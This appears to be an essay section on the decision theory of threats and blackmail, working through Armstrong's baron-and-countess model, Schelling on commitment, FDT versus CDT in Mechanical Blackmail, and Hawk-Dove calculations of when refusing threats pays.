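The baron avoids an endless regress, in which he predicts a countess who is predicting him, by supposing for each tactic he considers that she already knows he has adopted it. Armstrong writes this as two short programs. The baron's program runs the countess's program once for each tactic, with that tactic as input, and selects the tactic that is best for him. The countess's program finds the best act against whatever tactic it receives. If it receives none, it runs the baron's program to find out which tactic he will adopt. The baron's program then runs the countess's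 program with a tactic as input, so the calculation ends. Armstrong acknowledges that these programs are incomplete and could run forever against other kinds of opponent.

The name is misleading, because the baron doesn't know more than the countess. Each reads the other's code and correctly predicts what the other will do. The baron doesn't need a faster computer either, since her program can run his. One reader of the post argued that his advantage comes from how the two choose, not from knowledge. He picks his tactic for its effect on her, while she treats that tactic as settled.

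Two players therefore cannot both have this advantage over each other. For the countess to have it, the baron would have to treat her choice as fixed, which he cannot do while choosing his tactic in order to change it. When Armstrong imagines them both trying, the baron says that he will tell if she doesn't pay or if she tries to stop him from blackmailing her, and the countess says that she will never pay if he blackmails her. Each is making a rule about the other's rule, and neither treats the other's rule as fixed.

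Someone else could have the same power over the baron that he has over the countess. In Armstrong's example, the countess's brother, an archduke, will shoot the baron if he adopts the blackmail tactic or the blabbermouth tactic, and will otherwise leave him alone. The baron takes this rule as given, just as the countess would have taken the baron's rule as given, and he gives up the blackmail.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is also in this position. The agent can't make her choice depend on whether the predictor follows the rule for filling the opaque box, so she accepts the rule and decides how many boxes to take. She gets rich if she adapts to the rule by taking one box, while the countess loses 10 by adapting to her blackmailer's rule.

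### From copying to nuclear blackmail

Armstrong next has the pair play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The countess again chooses an act and the baron chooses a tactic:

| Baron's tactic | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copycat** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | (3, 3) |
| **Contrarian** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | (0, 5) |
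| **Trusting soul** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | (0, 5) |
| **Bastard** | Defect | Defect | Defect | (1, 1) |

The baron does best by copying her move. She then cooperates out of self-interest, and both get 3. She only has to see that his move will depend on hers, and doesn't have to be generous or resemble him.

Copying is the best of these four tactics, but the baron could do better if he can respond at random. Suppose he always defects when she defects, and cooperates with probability s when she cooperates. She then gets 3s on average from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if s is above one third. When she does, he averages 5 − 2s. By setting s just above one third, he gets almost 4.33 and leaves her barely more than 1. His position therefore gives him an advantage even in the ordinary game. But he can't push her below 1, because she can always get that much by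 defecting.

When both players can press Nuke, the countess loses this protection. The baron now has three possible responses to each of her three moves, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tactics. Armstrong's post gives the number as nine. If she presses Nuke, however, the baron's response makes no difference to the payoffs, so nine combinations of his responses to Cooperate and Defect do cover every case that matters. These are the payoffs for each combination when the countess makes her best reply, with the baron's first:

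| | He cooperates if she defects | He defects if she defects | He presses Nuke if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates if she cooperates** | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| **He defects if she cooperates** | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | (5, 0) |
| **He presses Nuke if she cooperates** | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | (−100, −100) |

The baron's best tactic is to defect if the countess cooperates and press Nuke otherwise, which Armstrong calls nuclear blackmail. She cooperates to avoid −100, and he gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.

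The baron could instead enforce a payoff of 3 each by cooperating if she cooperates and pressing Nuke if she defects. But if he cares only about his own payoff, he has no reason to do this, since she will cooperate even if he defects.

In both games, the countess works out how the baron will respond to each of her moves and picks the one that leaves her best off. This gets her 3 points in the ordinary game, when he copies her, and 0 in the nuclear game. If she always defected regardless of what he did, the baron could do no better than defect too, and she would get 1 point in either game. Compared with always defecting, adapting to him gains her 2 points when he promises to copy her and loses her 1 when he threatens her.

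Causal decision theory (CDT) does not protect her. If she follows CDT and learns that the baron has already committed himself to nuclear blackmail, she will cooperate, because cooperating causes him to defect instead of pressing Nuke. Unlike cooperation with a twin, giving in to blackmail does not depend on an unusual theory of choice.

### What promises and threats cost

Copying and nuclear blackmail each commit the baron to one response he would rather not make. If he has promised to copy the countess and she cooperates, he gets 3 points instead of the 5 he could have had by defecting, so he gives up 2 points whenever the promise works. With blackmail he loses 101 points, but only if the threat fails and he carries it out.

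He therefore has to consider how likely she is to defy him. Suppose she defects by mistake with probability e, whichever tactic he adopts. Nuclear blackmail is then worth 5 − 105e to him and copying 3 − 2e, so blackmail is better only if e is below about 1.9 per cent. The countess has to be careful too, because giving in can be worthwhile even when the threat is almost certainly a bluff.

One reader complained that Armstrong had assumed away the hardest part of the problem, which is convincing people that you will do something you would clearly rather not do. The economist Thomas Schelling had already examined this difficulty in *Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

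### Schelling on commitment

Schelling defines a threat as a claim that, if a certain thing happens, you will do something you would then clearly prefer not to do. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is usually only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

A simple commitment fixes what a player will do, which Schelling compares to moving first. A threat instead commits a player to a way of responding, so the other player has to move first. This is a problem for a blackmailer when both players move at once. Schelling's solution is for the blackmailer to demand that his victim promise in advance what she will do, and to back that demand with the threat. This works only if she can make a binding promise.

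Limiting one's own options can be useful even when nobody makes a threat. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a review on LessWrong, describes two people who parachute into the mountains and have to find each other. If one of them breaks her radio so that it can transmit but not receive, she can announce where she is and wait. Her partner can't persuade her to meet him halfway, so he has to do all the walking.

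According to Schelling, a person can commit himself to a threat in several ways. He can remove the option of backing down, like a driver who goes too fast to stop. He can hand the decision to someone who would want to carry out the threat. Or he can make backing down more painful, for example by arranging to look like a coward if he does. Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) also list manipulating risk as a way to make a commitment credible.

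If the baron relies on a penalty for backing down, it has to be large enough to change what he wants to do. His promise to copy the countess is believable only if the penalty exceeds the 2 points he could gain by breaking it, while his nuclear threat requires a penalty of more than 101 points. So it seems that people with only moderate powers of commitment could make deals but not threats.

The baron can avoid this problem by threatening a risk of Nuke instead of a certainty. Suppose he threatens to respond to the countess's defection by defecting too and running a 2 per cent risk of setting off Nuke. She would then get −1.02 on average by defecting, so she still prefers to cooperate and get 0. The baron would lose only 2.02 points on average by running the risk, so he needs a penalty hardly larger than the one that would support a promise. This assumes that he can set the risk precisely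 and that she knows what it is.

Schelling and Slantchev both reject the idea that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the victim more than the threatener, an idea Schelling attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In Schelling's example, if someone at breakfast has really arranged things so that he must blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast, you will give it to him as readily as if he had threatened to throw his eggs. Armstrong's examples fit this view, because the baron's threats work even though carrying them out would hurt him as much as the countess. Schelling accepts, however, that the harm to the threatener matters if either player might make a mistake, and the calculation with e confirms this.

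He also explains that a threat may need a promise to go with it. A government that threatens to pursue spies relentlessly must also promise immunity to those who come forward, or they won't reveal themselves. In the nuclear game the baron doesn't need to promise anything, because the countess gets 0 if she cooperates and he defects, which is still much better than −100, and he will want to defect anyway. If he cooperated when she cooperated and pressed Nuke when she defected, he would be combining a promise with a threat.

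### Leaders and followers

In standard game theory, the baron's position also closely resembles that of the leader in a Stackelberg game, which dates from 1934. The leader announces an act, and a follower chooses the best reply. Announcing a single move would not help the baron in either version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The countess would defect whether he announced Cooperate or Defect, so the most he could get is 1.

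In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a rule that makes her act depend on the follower's. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) surveys such games, which engineers have used to study road tolls and electricity prices. The ordinary Stackelberg game is a special case in which the leader's rule, like the baron's trusting-soul and bastard tactics, gives the same act whatever the follower does. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (Worku, Tsegaw and Kassa, 2022) extends the idea to several levels, which would suit the case of the archduke, the baron and the countess.

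An example from Groot and colleagues shows how much a leader can gain by announcing a rule. The leader chooses a number L, the follower chooses a number F, and each wants a low score. The leader's score is (F − 5)² + L², and the follower's is L² + F² − LF. If the leader can announce only a number, the follower will choose half of it. The leader's best choice is then 2, which gives her a score of 20 and the follower a score of 3. If she instead announces the rule L = 2F − 10, the follower's best choice is 5, which makes L equal to 0. Her score falls to 0, and his rises to 25.

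In contract theory, the follower often has a right to withdraw if the terms are too bad. Groot and colleagues note that the games they survey do not directly include this right. Defecting protects the countess in a similar way in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but not once the baron can press Nuke.

The idea that a player can gain by announcing a rule was therefore not new in 2010. Armstrong's model adds an explanation of how two agents could become leader and follower even if the rules of the game don't assign those roles. The baron leads because his program searches over tactics and hers accepts whichever one his finds. He can predict her move from her code, so the threat can work even if they move at the same time.

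The baron doesn't need to send the countess a message either. In Schelling's account, a threat has to reach its victim, so someone who doesn't understand the language may be safe from it. But the countess in Armstrong's model can discover the baron's tactic by running his program, so refusing to open her letters would not protect her.

Yudkowsky objected when Armstrong's original post implied that the countess could not escape. He wrote in the comments that his point was only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". She might decide not to pay, whatever the baron did. Armstrong replied that a countess who could stop treating the baron's tactic as fixed had never really treated it as fixed. The two positions are compatible because the blackmail works only through the way this countess makes decisions. If the baron can read in her code that she would refuse, his own calculation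 gives him no reason to threaten her.

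## Why a policy of refusing threats can pay

The baron has no reason to threaten a countess who would refuse. Yudkowsky bases a general argument about rational agents on this point, and *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* quotes it.

### The argument from the rock

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a rational agent should do at least as well for herself as a rock. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent who does worse than a rock could just copy it. He allows an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding.

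In the nuclear game, a rock that always defects gets 1 point, because an opponent who knows he is facing it does best by defecting too. The countess, who adapts to whatever rule the baron chooses, gets 0. She does worse than the rock, so by Yudkowsky's standard she is making a mistake.

He adds that nobody gains by threatening a rock. A player who commits to pressing Nuke against a rock that defects gets −100, when he could have had 1 by defecting. A player would adopt such a plan only if he predicted that the other player would respond by cooperating, and a rock defects whatever he plans.

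But a rock also can't make the deals that would get both players 3 points. The agent therefore does best if she negotiates when offered a deal but is as unresponsive to threats as a rock.

The premise about rocks doesn't hold against every opponent. Suppose a faulty machine will defect if the other player cooperates and press Nuke otherwise, and nobody built it to influence anyone. A rock that defects gets −100 against this machine, while an agent who adapts gets 0. The premise holds for opponents whose plans depend on the kind of player they expect to meet. Even then, the agent's refusal has to be predictable. An agent who seems likely to give in but then defects also gets −100.

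### Comparing policies

We can check the argument by treating the decision as a choice among policies. Suppose the opponent knows the agent's policy and picks the plan that is best for him in response. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the study of conditional plans back to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

The opponent can make an offer, by committing himself to copy her move, or a threat, by committing himself to nuclear blackmail. Her policy settles whether she cooperates or defects in response to each. These are the payoffs when he picks his best plan, with hers first:

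| | She gives in to the threat | She refuses the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts the offer** | (0, 5) | (3, 3) |
| **She rejects the offer** | (0, 5) | (1, 1) |

If she would give in to the threat, he makes it, because it gets him 5 points and an offer would get him at most 3. She then gets 0, even if she would also have accepted an offer. If she would reject both, she defects whatever he does, so he defects too. If she would accept the offer but refuse the threat, he would get 3 from the offer, 1 from defecting and −100 from the threat, so he makes the offer.

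FairBot already refuses threats, although it contains no rule about them. A blackmailing program never cooperates, so FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect, leaving both owners with −100. But a player who expects to meet FairBot has no reason to submit a blackmailing program, since he can get 3 by submitting FairBot. Two FairBots are therefore still a program equilibrium in the nuclear game.

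The table also shows why it matters whether functional decision theory (FDT) selects acts or policies. Refusing a threat is worth 3 to the agent if she would have accepted an offer and 1 if she would not. An agent who considers only the threat in front of her therefore can't tell what refusing is worth until she settles how she would have responded to the offer. Selecting a policy avoids this problem because she chooses her responses to the threat and the offer together.

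This comparison gives the agent an advantage, however, because it assumes that the opponent treats her policy as fixed, which puts her in the baron's position. If she could rely on him to do that, she would do even better by threatening him, because he would cooperate and she would get 5. Accepting offers and refusing threats is her best policy only if he would refuse threats too. The comparison supports refusing threats once the opponent is known to adapt to her policy, but it doesn't show that he will adapt, and some opponents may commit to a threat whatever she would do.

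How well refusing threats works also depends on how often opponents make mistakes. Suppose an opponent wrongly concludes with probability e that she would give in, and then carries out his threat. If she otherwise gets 3 from a deal, her average is 3 − 103e, which is better than the 0 she would get by giving in as long as e is below about 2.9 per cent. A rock averages 1 − 101e, which is above 0 only if e is below about 1 per cent. Being open to deals therefore lets her tolerate more mistakes and still do better than if she gave in.

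Whether refusing pays also depends on the size of the demand. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice threatens to press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, unless he sends her $1,000. If she always makes this threat when she expects him to pay, a policy of paying costs Bob $1,000. A policy of refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice misjudges him and presses the button, and otherwise nothing. Refusing is cheaper on average if this happens less than one time in ten. In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm, so a small demand backed by enormous harm is the hardest kind to refuse.

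*Factors of extortion scenarios* also points out that giving in encourages other people to make threats, so paying may end up costing much more than $1,000. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can therefore refuse, because her refusal causes others to leave her alone. The theories differ on whether to refuse when refusing has no such later benefits.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares examine such a case, which Soares and Fallenstein described earlier. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it, and it stops only if the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Because he doesn't want to incriminate himself, he runs the program only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving his letter. He predicts her perfectly,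 and she receives the letter.

A follower of CDT pays because the program is already running and paying $1,000 will stop it from costing her $1,000,000. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays because, given that she has the letter, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. CDT recommends paying here, but not in response to the termite letter, because here paying prevents the harm.

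The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so he sends both of them letters. Either would have paid to bind herself to refuse if she had been offered the chance before the blackmailer made his prediction, but afterwards it would have been useless. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a similar effect of timing in games where players commit themselves one after another. A player can deter a threat with a threat of her own if she commits first. If she commits last, her commitment is in effect the final move of the game and comes too late to influence the others.

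A follower of FDT refuses without having bound herself. Her model contains one variable for what her decision function outputs when she receives the letter and another for what it outputs when she doesn't. The blackmailer's prediction determines which of them controls her act. Since she has the letter, she intervenes on the first variable:

- If she sets it to "pay", the blackmailer predicts that she will pay, so he runs the program and she loses $1,000.
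- If she sets it to "refuse", he predicts that she will refuse, so he doesn't run the program and she loses nothing.

When she considers refusing, she therefore imagines that no letter arrived, although she is holding one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she still uses the letter to identify which variable to set, since she learns from it that she is now working out what to do on receiving blackmail. The blackmailer worked out the same thing when he predicted her, so she supposes that any change in her answer would also have changed his. If he predicts perfectly, no follower of FDT ever receives the letter, and her reasoning about it takes place only in his model of her.

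An imperfect blackmailer will sometimes send it to her. Suppose there is a 0.09 per cent chance that he wrongly predicts she would pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so she still refuses. If the chance were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011 per cent, which appears to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

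### What the agent has already observed

The same reasoning explains why followers of FDT keep their side of a deal. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert and would count her death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and pay the driver. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies 99 per cent of the time.

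Once the agent is in the city, paying brings her no benefit, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. Their followers know this and cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. If the driver misjudges 1 per cent of payers and 1 per cent of non-payers, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, mostly because of the chance of being left to die. A policy of not paying costs $990,000 on average, so a follower of FDT pays.

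Yudkowsky believed that timeless decision theory (TDT) could already handle this case, even though agents who follow it take account of what they have observed. The agent is in the city because of the driver's forecast, which depends on the output of her computation. If she supposes a different output, she must also suppose that the driver made a different forecast and didn't give her a lift.

TDT has a problem when the agent observes something that doesn't depend on her computation, such as how the coin landed in Dai's example. A follower of TDT who learns that it landed heads therefore treats this as settled and keeps her $100, whereas Dai's updateless agent pays. Yudkowsky said he had no general theory that recommended paying.

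With a perfect blackmailer, TDT should agree with FDT, because the letter depends on the output of the agent's computation. The two seem to disagree when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose a follower of TDT is certain that she would refuse, and the letter arrives anyway. She can conclude that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If his mistakes happen by chance, her decision had no effect on this one. Once she treats the mistake as settled, refusing will cost her $1,000,000, so she pays. A blackmailer who understood this would have expected her to pay. An updateless agent still gives the mistake its original probability of 0.09 per cent and refuses. FDT does the same.

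*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might also refrain from making threats. Before she knows her role, she is as likely to be a victim as a threatener. If players like her always threaten when they can and their victims give in, she gets 5 as the threatener or 0 as the victim in the nuclear game, an average of 2.5. If they all make deals instead, she gets 3. So she might refuse to threaten anyone even after learning that she has the upper hand. This argument requires a strong correlation between her decision and those of the other players. It also depends on the payoffs, since threatening would have the higher average if mutual cooperation gave each player less than 2.5.

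### The case for paying once the letter has arrived

Many people will find it absurd to refuse to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, because the agent can keep her secret for $1,000 and nothing she does can unsend the letter. Schwarz's objection about the two transparent boxes also applies here, since getting richer on average does not, in his view, make a choice rational. If the blackmailer errs 0.09 per cent of the time, nine in every 10,000 followers of FDT receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 by refusing.

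Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They think an agent should be willing to do badly in the situation she actually observes if the same decision makes her better off on average across the situations she might have faced. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as if one were already bound to it.

The hitchhiker's case gives this reply some intuitive support. She too pays after receiving the benefit, and many people think she should. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that her problem is equivalent to the one with transparent boxes, in which most people would take the extra $1,000. They suspect that framing explains the difference, but they also mention that the hitchhiker would betray someone who saved her life if she didn't pay. The example is weaker evidence for FDT as a result, because a person might want to pay out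 of gratitude or because she promised.

Critics might also object that a follower of FDT is deluded, because she acts as if she could control a mathematical function or a past event. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Topper does, that the same objection applies to followers of CDT. In a deterministic world an agent can take only one action, yet a follower of CDT chooses by imagining herself taking others.

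They also consider whether an FDT agent would want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. By her own reasoning she would not, because if her decision procedure allowed that exception, the blackmailer would have predicted it and she would receive more letters. But a defender of CDT can still say, as in Newcomb's problem, that an agent is right to pay once the letter arrives, even though she was right to want a commitment to refuse beforehand.

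In practice, the two theories may often recommend the same act. FDT recommends refusing in this example only if someone who would refuse has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving the letter. Few human blackmailers could predict their victims that accurately. With a demand of $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent.

### What counts as a threat

An agent who accepts offers and refuses threats must be able to tell them apart. Here, a threat is a conditional plan to harm another person at a cost to oneself, adopted only because of how that person is expected to respond. The cost distinguishes a threat from a warning, such as telling a trespasser that one will call the police. The trespasser should take a warning into account as she would any other fact, such as the weather.

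Distinguishing a threat from an offer is harder. When the baron promises to copy the countess's move, his plan is conditional, it leaves him 2 points worse off if she cooperates, and he adopts it only because he expects her to respond. It therefore meets every part of the definition of a threat except harm, and whether something is a harm depends on what one compares it with.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* compares each outcome with a "default option", which might be what a person would do if they were simply maximizing their own utility. Trade makes both sides better off than the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets something in return. This distinction works well in the nuclear game, where the natural default is mutual defection. The countess gets 1 point by default, 3 if she accepts an offer and 0 if she gives in to a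 threat.

A creditor's demand is a harder case. Commenters on the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* agree that tenants and mortgage holders who refuse threats should still pay what they owe. One explains that a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that he can let the property to someone who will. Eviction is in the landlord's interest, so telling the tenant about it is a warning rather than a threat.

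But suppose that evicting her would cost him more than he could recover, and he evicts only so that tenants will expect it. His plan then harms her, costs him money and depends on how he expects her to respond. It looks like a threat if the default is the situation after she has moved in, but if the default is the situation before she signed the lease, it is part of a deal that both of them preferred to having no lease. She also has the same reason to pay as the hitchhiker, because a landlord who had predicted that she wouldn't pay would not have let her move in. A gangster who collects protection money can't defend himself this way, because his victims would have been better off if he had never approached them.

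Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are harder to classify. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that if a selfish person would by default walk past, such a punishment is technically extortion. Yet most people benefit from living under a law like this. The essay suggests asking whether the general practice helps or harms the average person, and uses the same test to explain why people condemn extortion but accept proportionate retaliation. The test may explain how people use the words, but it is less useful to an agent deciding how to respond, because a practice can benefit most people and still leave her worse off.

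A person can also change his own default. Suppose a newspaper offers the baron 150 to reveal the affair. Revealing it would still lose him 100, but he would now gain 50 overall, so he wants to do it whatever the countess does. If she pays him 75 to stay silent, both are better off than if he had sold the story, and the payment counts as trade. But if he arranged the newspaper's offer only to get money from her, he has made a threat in two steps. The definition therefore has to cover why he created his incentives as well as the incentives themselves.

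The discussion on LessWrong illustrates this distinction with boulders. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolls into the road naturally. According to one contributor, followers of logical decision theories would not swerve if someone had pushed the boulder into the road because he expected drivers to swerve. Another objects that agents then have an incentive to disguise themselves as part of nature.

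A follower of FDT can deal with some of these cases without deciding what to call them. She compares how likely she is to face a plan under a policy of giving in and under a policy of refusing. A natural boulder is equally likely to appear either way, so she swerves. A perfect blackmailer sends his letter only if she would pay, so she refuses. If she can't tell whether a boulder is natural, she weighs the two possibilities. By the same comparison, she accepts good offers, because people make them only to those who would accept. The most useful baseline for her is therefore what the other person would do if he expected her to ignore his plan. The baron would stay silent, the driver would leave her in the desert and the landlord would let the property to someone else. But to use this baseline she must work out what the other person would do, and FDT provides no general method for that.

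An agent who refuses threats commits herself to an act that may hurt both sides in order to influence someone else, so her refusal may look like a threat too. A comment on *review planecrash*, a LessWrong review of a work of fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that it is not one, because it only prevents the other player from getting more than a fair share. The comment adds that if he does the same to her, he is doing what she would want him to do anyway. In the nuclear game, the refusal is mild, because a blackmailer whose target defects can still defect and get 1 point. The argument is less convincing when the two players disagree about what share is fair, because each may then see the other's refusal as an attempt to extort more.

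## Threateners who commit whatever the reply

A policy of refusing threats protects an agent only from opponents who would leave her alone if they expected her to refuse. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, describes an opponent who would threaten her anyway. He commits to pressing Nuke against anyone who doesn't cooperate, including a rock that always defects. He loses 101 points by nuking a rock, but if he spared rocks, his victims would gain by making themselves always defect too, because a spared rock gets 1 point and a victim who gives in gets 0. He accepts this occasional loss so that his other victims keep giving in.

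Yudkowsky argues that an agent should do at least as well as a rock, except against opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. This threatener is one of those opponents. But he punishes rocks for profit, not out of spite, so such opponents may be more common than the exception suggests.

Part of his profit could come from reputation. If he faces many victims in turn, those who have seen him nuke a rock will take his next threat seriously. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the mafia and school bullies as examples of people who gain from carrying out threats, but says the effect on reputation will probably be bad for the threatener in most cases. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma excludes such later benefits. In a single play, the threatener has to rely on his victim reading his program before she decides what kind of player to be, and seeing that turning into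 a rock would not save her.

Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, describes a similar situation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island, and one controls the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim can free himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. This works because the bomber, unlike the threatener who nukes rocks, has neglected to threaten that he will ignore such a change.

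Governments do something similar when they punish offenders to deter others. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* concluded that even a very clever citizen should take the threat of punishment seriously. Mikhail Samin, who wrote the post, replied that if most citizens were that clever, they would overthrow a government that made unfair demands. His reply relies on many victims acting together, which a single victim of the threatener can't count on.

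### Hawks and Doves

The LessWrong user points out that such a threatener turns the game into Hawk–Dove, also called Chicken after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A Hawk commits to nuclear blackmail, as the baron did. A Dove gives in to Hawks and makes a deal with other Doves. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
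| **Hawk** | (−100, −100) | (5, 0) |
| **Dove** | (0, 5) | (3, 3) |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one Hawk and one Dove are an equilibrium, whichever player is the Hawk. There is also an equilibrium in which the players choose at random. Suppose that a share h of a large population are Hawks, and that players meet in random pairs without knowing what they will face. A Hawk averages 5(1 − h) − 100h, or 5 − 105h. A Dove averages 3(1 − h), because she gets nothing from a Hawk. The two averages are equal when h = 1/51, or one Hawk in every 51 players. If Hawks are rarer than this, they do better than Doves and can be expected to spread, and if they are more common, they do worse. At the equilibrium everyone averages about 2.94, slightly less than the 3 they would get if all were Doves.

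Two exact twins would both choose Dove, because they always choose alike and so get either 3 each or −100 each. Much weaker dependence has the same effect. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that her opponent is carrying out the same computation and will reach the same conclusion, and that he will otherwise be a Dove. She expects 3 as a Dove and 5 − 105p as a Hawk, so she should be a Dove if p is above 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore gives a player a strong reason not to become a Hawk if even a few of her opponents reason as she does.

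FDT doesn't help a victim who meets a Hawk who committed to his threat without considering her. His plan stays the same whatever her decision function outputs, so she compares 0 for giving in with −100 for refusing. FDT recommends giving in, just as it recommends defecting against a rock that cooperates. Her choice may depend on the same computation as the choices of a thousand other victims, but this doesn't help her unless the Hawk's choice depends on it too.

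The Hawk–Dove table leaves out the player Yudkowsky recommends, who accepts deals and refuses threats. Such a refuser gets 3 from a Dove or another refuser and −100 from a Hawk. If the number of Hawks is fixed, she never does better than a Dove and sometimes does much worse. Refusing can benefit her only by reducing the number of threats she faces.

### How many victims must give in, and how many threats must depend on it

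Whether a threatener gains from committing himself depends on how many of his victims give in. Suppose he would get 3 from each victim by making a deal instead, he can't tell before committing whether a particular victim will give in, and his threats bring him no benefits outside the game. If a share y of victims give in and he nukes the rest, he averages 5y − 100(1 − y), or 105y − 100. This is above 3 only if y is above 103/105, or about 98.1 per cent. Each success gets him 2 points more than a deal and each refusal 103 points less, so he needs 52 successes to make up for one refusal. If his alternative were mutual defection instead of a deal, he would need more than about 96.2 per cent of victims to give in.

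The highest share of refusals the threatener can face without ending up worse off is 2 in 105, slightly below the share of Hawks in the Hawk–Dove game, 1 in 51. A Dove in that game can also meet a Hawk and lose the deal she would otherwise have made, so a player gives up slightly less by becoming a Hawk.

A victim who is known to give in gets 0 from each threat she receives. If she were known to refuse, a share a of those threats would never be made, and she would get 3 from a deal each time. The rest would come from opponents who commit themselves whatever she does, and would leave her with −100 each. She would average 3a − 100(1 − a), or 103a − 100, so refusing is better for her only if a is above 100/103, or about 97.1 per cent. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for opponents who misjudge her, with stubborn opponents in place of mistaken ones. It assumes that opponents can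 learn her policy before they commit, that they always carry out their threats, and that a deal is available when nobody threatens her.

Both figures are high because Nuke is so destructive, which makes it risky both to commit to a threat and to refuse one. If each player lost 10 instead of 100, threateners would gain by committing once about 87 per cent of victims gave in, and victims would gain by refusing once about 77 per cent of threats depended on the victim's policy.

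With these payoffs, either of two situations can arise. In one, victims nearly always give in, so threatening is worthwhile, and if the threateners are committed whatever happens, so is giving in. In the other, victims nearly always refuse, so nobody gains by threatening, and victims lose nothing by refusing because no threats arrive. The second situation is less secure than it looks, because players who would give in do just as well there as players who would refuse. Those who would give in could become more common without anyone noticing, until threatening was worthwhile again.

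Refusers also protect other people. If threateners can't tell their victims apart, two refusers in every 105 victims are enough to make threats unprofitable. But a refuser who is threatened suffers the harm alone, while everyone else benefits without taking that risk. Refusing is more attractive if threateners can see who refuses, or if many victims' decisions depend on the same reasoning.

### Whether a rock is a natural boulder

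So far, each threatener has either been responsive to his victim's policy or not. In practice, an opponent who was responsive can make himself look as unresponsive as a rock. Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threat, even if it seems that nothing the agent does will affect it. He argues that an agent who does this will have far fewer stones thrown at her. The stone stands for a player whose behaviour is fixed in a game with known payoffs. His advice doesn't cover natural boulders, which he agrees drivers should avoid.

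A commenter on the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) explains that the rock's present inability to respond doesn't matter, because a refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The agent is negotiating with whoever made that decision, even if only the rock is left of him. A reader discussing Samin's post describes a similar case, in which companies employ customer-service staff to turn complaints away and give them no authority to negotiate. The staff can't change the company's terms, but the company chose to have customers deal with people who lack that authority.

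This seems the right way to apply FDT, as long as the earlier decision depended on what the agent would do. A threatener who turned himself into a rock because he expected her to give in is not like a natural boulder, but one who would have done it anyway is like a boulder for her decision, even if he was once an intelligent agent with selfish aims.

She may be unable to tell which kind of rock she faces. The commenter argues that disguises will eventually fail, because agents will start to suspect every rock if most are former threateners. But with the payoffs here, a simple majority is not enough. The victim's calculation also applies to rocks, so she should refuse a rock of unknown origin only if more than 97.1 per cent of such rocks would not be there if she were known to refuse. If one rock in 20 is natural, she should give in to all of them, and the disguised threateners will get what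 they demand. If the weapon did 10 in damage instead of 100, she could refuse unless nearly a quarter of the rocks were natural.

Opponents who committed to their threats whatever the reply, without thinking about the countess at all, pose a further difficulty. One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* suggested in 2010 that she should give in only to irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made that way. When someone objected that this describes any ordinary blackmailer, the reader answered that ordinary blackmailers don't try to blackmail people known to refuse.

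In April 2025 *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* withdrew part of its argument because of a similar exception. Suppose an agent gives in to a rock only if it became one before realising that she would make this exception. She does better against such rocks and doesn't seem to encourage more of them, since anyone counting on the exception doesn't qualify for it. But then an opponent does best by committing himself without foreseeing her response. She could try to exclude opponents who kept themselves ignorant on purpose, but she would have to tell them apart from those who simply didn't know.

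### What it means to commit first

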